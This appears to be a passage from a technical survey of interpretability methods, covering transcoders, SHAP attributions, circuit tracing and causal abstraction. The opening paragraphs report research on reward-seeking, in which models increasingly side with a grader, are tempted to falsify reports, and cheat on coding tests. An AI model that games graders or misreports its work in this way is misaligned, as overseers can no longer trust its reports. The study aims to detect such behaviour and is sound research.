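A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern, because the leadership's preference was always the reverse of the grader's. The gap between the columns grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. The gap was also much larger for the late version in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports.

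The trend was similar for harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the models sided with the grader more as training continued, while their choices in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed much less. In a separate experiment, an open model that had learned to cheat on coding tests was far more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences than the same model without that training, with a gap of 86 points rather than 33. For a second open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

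To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership, then tried to identify which was which. The method worked for all three on short programming tasks. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly, perhaps because the original model already did.

The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. It also relies on surrogates, which are copies of the original model trained on invented documents. Højmark and colleagues assume that this training changed only the intended beliefs, but they did not compare the copies with the originals on a broad range of unrelated prompts. The comparison between early and late versions is more reliable than any single figure because both versions went through the same procedure.

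### Testing a claim about goals

Before claiming that an agent pursues a goal, researchers should use that goal to predict what the agent will do in new situations, then run the agent to test the prediction. Rival goals must lead to different actions in these situations. For example, moving the coin to the left separates "collect the coin" from "run right", and moving the correct answer separates "answer correctly" from "choose A". Rewards that differ only by potential shaping don't need separating, since the same actions are optimal under all of them.

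The predictions should also beat a simpler guess, for example that the agent will repeat what it did in the most similar recorded situation. If they don't, the reward adds nothing to a description of past behaviour. Even good predictions support the claim only for situations like those tested. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, because a model might think about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

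Successful predictions don't show whether the agent represents the goal internally or has a collection of habits that produce the same actions. Finding out requires intervening inside the network. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic test of Claude Fable 5 in which researchers altered the model's activations to suppress its representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, which is evidence that it was using that representation.

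## Replacement models inside language models

A surrogate that copies a network's outputs can reach them by different steps. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by replacing each of the network's internal parts with a readable model trained to imitate it. The surrogate then has to match the network at many intermediate points as well as at the output. Such agreement is much better evidence about mechanism than matching outputs alone, but a replacement can still compute its part's output in a different way.

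### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Most language models are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each word-piece in the text. Each layer adds to this list twice. An attention block brings in information from earlier word-pieces, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each word-piece separately. An MLP's neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One suspected reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

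The sparse autoencoders that we met in the truth-probe study undo some of this mixing. An autoencoder approximates the activations $h$ at one point in the network as

$$h\approx b+\sum_i a_i(h)\,d_i$$

where $a_i(h)$ is the activity of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises the error in this approximation plus a penalty on active features. People then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

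A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It reads the input $x$ of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)\approx b+\sum_i a_i(x)\,d_i$$

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to study how the small language model GPT-2 handles "greater than" comparisons.

An autoencoder is a surrogate for a layer's activations, while a transcoder is a surrogate for the layer's computation. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) thinks researchers underestimated the significance of moving from one to the other. If an autoencoder's features are understandable and reproduce the activations, they are a valid description of what the activations contain. A transcoder can pass the same checks and still misdescribe the layer's computation, because it may produce the right output in a different way.

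### SHAP scores for sparse features

Knowing what a feature responds to does not tell us how it affects the output. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether standard attribution methods could show this effect. They used an autoencoder with 32,768 features on one layer of GPT-2 Small and trained two probes to predict from the features whether a film review was positive. SHAP and two gradient-based methods then scored each feature's contribution to a probe's prediction. To check the scores, they changed 116 features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

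| Probe | Feature scores | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | **0.26** | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.10 | **0.41** |
| Multilayer | SHAP | **0.28** | −0.16 |
| Multilayer | Integrated gradients | **0.28** | −0.05 |
| Multilayer | Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Multilayer | Probe weights | −0.01 | – |

The correlations in bold remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Xie and Al-Moubayed count 6 of 15 as significant, but SHAP and the two gradient methods give identical scores on a linear probe, so one result counts three times. Without the repeats, 4 of 11 remained significant. SHAP scores only weakly indicated which features mattered, and did not indicate whether those features pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful".

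On the multilayer probe, the three attribution methods agreed with one another much more closely (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. An analyst who took this agreement as confirmation of the attributions would have been misled.

The SHAP scores describe a probe, while the interventions test GPT-2, so these results don't show that SHAP explained the probes badly. Someone who applies SHAP to a probe and reports the result as a fact about the language model relies on two surrogates, the autoencoder and the probe.

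In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, the scores identified the affected features fairly well (0.79, where 0.5 is chance). When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the scores did barely better than chance (0.52).

### Circuit tracing step by step

Ameisen and colleagues traced the computation from feature to feature instead of using a probe. They applied their method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model.

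**1. Train a cross-layer transcoder.** An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features' activity and the predicted MLP output are

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

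JumpReLU sets any activity below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error at every layer plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each word-piece, and a normalised error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active, and a normalised error of 21.7%.

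The second step is to build the replacement model, in which the transcoder's predictions replace all the MLP outputs while attention runs as usual. This model predicted the same next word-piece as the original on half of the test prompts. The prompts were harder than typical text because Ameisen and colleagues used only cases where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%.

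**3. Correct it for one prompt.** They run the original model on the prompt, record each MLP's output, and add the transcoder's error back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their values from that run. The resulting *local replacement model* gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

**4. Draw the graph.** With attention and scaling frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

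$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Other arrows start from the words of the prompt and from "error nodes", which stand for the corrections. A pruning step removes about nine-tenths of the nodes at a cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained, and researchers group similar features by hand.

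In the fifth step, the researchers change a feature's contribution inside the original network and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

For the prompt "36+59=", Haiku's graph had one path for the last digit (6 + 9 ends in 5) and others for the rough size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path weakened, the size paths stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. This suggests that the last-digit path is separate from the size paths. The new last digit, 8, is what 9 + 9 would give, but Ameisen and colleagues warn against concluding much from this, because suppressing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, while 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

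### Exact agreement on one prompt

The match in step 3 is no evidence that the mechanisms are the same, because the error terms would produce it for any transcoder. Suppose the two thermometers from the earlier example read 1 and 0.9. The surrogate, which uses the wrong one, is too low by 0.1, so the local version becomes

$$g_{\text{local}}(x_1,x_2)=x_2+0.1$$

and returns 1, exactly like the network. If we then raise the first reading to 2, the network's output rises to 2 and the surrogate's stays at 1. A surrogate that always returned 0 would also match perfectly, with an error term of 1.

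A useless surrogate like that would be easy to spot, because everything in its graph would come from the error node. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the influence on the answer they can trace back through features to the prompt. The share was 61% in one graph they present as representative. A high share suggests that the corrections are small, but not that the surrogate has the right mechanism. In the thermometer example, the surrogate's own calculation produces nine-tenths of the output even though it is the wrong calculation.

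### How well the interventions agree

Ameisen and colleagues compared their replacement models with the originals in several ways.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Predicted influence of one feature on another, against the effect of removing it | Rank correlation of 0.72 |
| Direction of a change's effects, one layer later | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 |
| Full effects of a change, one layer later | Normalised squared error of about 0.4 |

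The figure of 0.72 is an average over 20 prompts, and the test's setup probably almost guarantees part of it. If the graph has an arrow from feature A to feature B, suppressing A in the original network is nearly certain to weaken B, because the test freezes attention, which makes the connection between them a fixed weight. Ameisen and colleagues point this out themselves. The informative part of the test is whether the effect continues from B to C and on to the answer.

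Agreement gets much worse over several layers. The direction of the effects drifts gradually, but their size can be very inaccurate. Larger transcoders reproduced the original's outputs more often, but their responses to interventions were slightly less like the original's. Someone who chose a transcoder only by how often it reproduces the original's outputs could therefore get a slightly worse account of the mechanism.

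The case studies look better than these averages, partly because their tests are more forgiving. Researchers changed whole groups of features and usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Switching a feature off often didn't change the answer, so they set it to a negative multiple of its normal activity. The results support claims such as "the last-digit features affect the last digit", but not the exact weight of each arrow.

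### What the graphs leave out

When attention is frozen, a graph can show what information moved between words but not why it moved. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for the text after "(B)", but did not show how Haiku identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

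Error nodes can also hide the important step. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though a model may answer a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" features.

The features may be narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

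Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Understanding a graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work.

### Transcoders that take a different route

Nobody knows the true mechanism of a large language model well enough to mark a transcoder's answer. Olah therefore built a toy case in which the mechanism is known. The original takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

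$$|x_i|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly the original network's ReLU neurons. Olah then trained a new transcoder on data in which 5% of the examples were the same list, three 1s followed by 0s. It developed a feature that recognised this list and produced the whole answer at once. The transcoder had memorised the list, whereas the original network processes it like any other.

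The sparsity penalty explains why the transcoder memorises the list. Handling the list number by number takes three active features, while memorising it takes one. If the list appears often enough, training favours memorising it, and the reconstruction error need not rise. In a real language model, a feature that seems to show memorisation may therefore come from repeated text in the transcoder's own training data.

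Olah removed the memorising feature by also training the transcoder to match the original's slopes, as in the Sobolev training described earlier, but the other features stayed slightly distorted. Olah calls the note very preliminary and does not think slopes should match perfectly in a real model, since some may be side effects of packing many concepts into few neurons.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows a different failure, in a hand-built network that computes

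$$(a\ \text{XOR}\ b)\ \text{AND}\ (c\ \text{XOR}\ d)$$

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network's first layer computes the XORs and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features were active. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the second layer's output directly. A researcher reading the transcoder would conclude that the network answers in one step, but removing the connection between the network's layers breaks the network.

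Here again, training led the surrogate to a solution with a lower penalty. The penalty depends on the overall length of a feature's output weights, counted across all layers. A feature that writes with strength 1 to two layers has a length of $\sqrt2\approx1.4$, while two separate features that each write with strength 1 to one layer have a combined length of 2. An active early feature can therefore take over work in later layers with little added penalty.

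Evidence from real models is consistent with this but indirect. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, whereas separate transcoders for each layer had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions to the answer came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder. With separate transcoders, the contributions built up steadily over all the layers. Some of this concentration in early layers may be the intended benefit of merging repeated features. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which seven successive Copenhagen features collapse into one layer, and accept that such merging can hide real steps.

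### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

A stand-in for an internal part of a model is fitted on a particular distribution of inputs, just as a LIME model is. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) showed how this can affect predictions about new situations. They trained small transformers to complete sequences of nested brackets, for example by choosing the last bracket in "{[()]}". The training sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep.

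The second attention layer finds the most recent bracket that is still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified this layer by compressing the vectors that determine which positions it attends to, keeping only the few dimensions in which they varied most. They ran the simplified layer inside the original model so they could compare the simplified and original models directly. On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions with as few as four dimensions. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Anyone using it to predict the original's behavior would have expected errors that the original did not make. Grouping similar vectors instead of reducing their dimensions had the same drawback.

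Another simplification made the layer attend only to the bracket it scored highest. This needs no data to fit, and it was faithful on new patterns too. But on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model slightly more often, so the simplified model would have led people to expect too much of the original.

Larger models trained on Java code showed similar gaps when Friedman and colleagues tested them on other programming languages. The gaps were wider for predictions that depend on one exact feature, such as bracket matching, than for those that can draw on many local clues. These models are tiny by current standards, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about today's systems. But testing a simplified model only on familiar inputs would have missed the errors in both directions.

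### Causal abstraction

The strictest tests of mechanism check whether the network behaves like a proposed algorithm under interventions on the algorithm's intermediate steps. If it does, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

Suppose a network sees four shapes and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm has three steps:

1. Set $L$ to "yes" if the first two shapes match, and "no" otherwise.
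2. Set $R$ in the same way for the last two.
3. Answer "yes" if $L=R$, and "no" otherwise.

For the base input (circle, circle, star, square), $L$ is "yes" and $R$ is "no", so the answer is "no". For a source input whose first two shapes differ, $L$ is "no". If we copy this value into the algorithm's run on the base input, $L$ and $R$ agree, so the answer becomes "yes".

An *interchange intervention* does the same to the network. The researcher copies the activations that supposedly hold $L$ from the source run into the base run, then lets the network finish. If the hypothesis is right, the network's answer should also change to "yes". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) treats an algorithm with 100% accuracy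 as a faithful explanation under the interventions performed. That claim is much broader than an attribution graph's, which covers one prompt.

The variable $L$ may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually have to search for it. They train an *alignment map* $\phi$ that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates between the two runs, and convert back with $\phi^{-1}$. In distributed alignment search, the standard method, $\phi$ is a rotation. Training adjusts it until the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's, so the map is fitted to produce the agreement that researchers then report as evidence.

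### When any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test is empty if $\phi$ can be any reversible function. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that performs the task:

- There are countably many possible inputs, as there are for text.
- Each layer's activations differ for every input, so no information is lost.
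- At every layer, some activations would produce each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

A swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no real input produces. The network's normal behaviour doesn't determine which activations this combination should correspond to, so $\phi^{-1}$ can send it to any activations that give the answer the algorithm requires, in effect carrying out the algorithm itself.

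The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. The experiments show that learning one can be surprisingly easy. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, Pythia language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on held-out examples, even though an untrained model can't do the task. On the task with two pairs, the same approach reached over 80% for a small random network.

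Flexible maps also removed evidence about where in the network a variable is. With linear maps, the variables for the two pairs were much harder to find in the trained network's third layer than in earlier ones. With non-linear maps, they seemed equally easy to find in every layer.

### Which restrictions are defensible

An alignment map, like a probe, can supply the structure it is supposed to find if it is flexible enough. The strictest option is to allow no map and require each variable to have its own neurons, but this would miss most of what a network represents if the network spreads concepts over many neurons.

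Linear maps are the usual compromise, and there is some evidence for them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known pretrained large language model in which a causal variable has a non-linear representation. It also describes small recurrent networks with plainly non-linear representations, so restricting the maps to linear ones relies on an assumption about how the particular network works. A better reason for the restriction is that linear maps can fail. For the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

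But linear maps can also produce false positives. Suppose a network copies its input $x$ into its first and third hidden neurons and leaves the second at 0. Its output is twice the second neuron plus the third, which equals $x$. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) for input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for input 5. If we run the network on 1 but replace the component along the direction halfway between the first two neurons with its value for input 5, the activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is $2\times2+1=5$. This direction then appears to carry $x$ to the output, even though the first neuron has no effect on the output and the second is always 0 in normal use.

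Makelov and colleagues, who devised this example, call the result an illusion. Wu and colleagues reply that it is a fact about the network's geometry. They show that Makelov and colleagues' test for illusions would also reject the third neuron, even though that neuron carries the signal. This is a good objection to the test, but the swap still isn't evidence of how the network normally computes its output.

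*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the network does use one of the directions. Suppose one direction in a language model reflects whether the subject is a man or a woman, and a separate direction controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear map can join the two, so that copying "woman" into a sentence about a man changes the verb to "are". The model then seems to follow a rule that women take plural verbs. That rule is easy to reject, because the unaltered model writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". A false account of the intermediate steps would be harder to catch if it still gave the right final answers. In real language models, distributed alignment search found such "parasite features" on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

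A linear map is therefore a reasonable default for language models, but high interchange accuracy needs controls. Researchers should choose the type of map before they see the results, then fit the same type to an untrained copy of the network and to algorithms they know the network does not use. If these also score well, the original result is little evidence for the proposed algorithm. Testing on new kinds of input helps to detect a map that has memorised its training pairs. To detect joined directions, researchers can check whether the direction that changes the answer normally varies with the proposed variable. A non-linear map needs independent evidence that the network represents the variable in that form.

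To say where a variable is, researchers also need to show that it has a separate block of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not establish this by itself.

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found a similar problem in image models. Some earlier studies had tested explanations made of concepts, such as "car tyre", by using a second model to reconstruct the network's output from them. The second model was often complex enough to make up for poor concepts. Kumar and Ahuja replaced it with a simple weighted sum and checked that scores fell as they swapped in more random concepts. The earlier measures failed this check. Under the new measure, many convincing explanations that had scored well turned out to be unfaithful.
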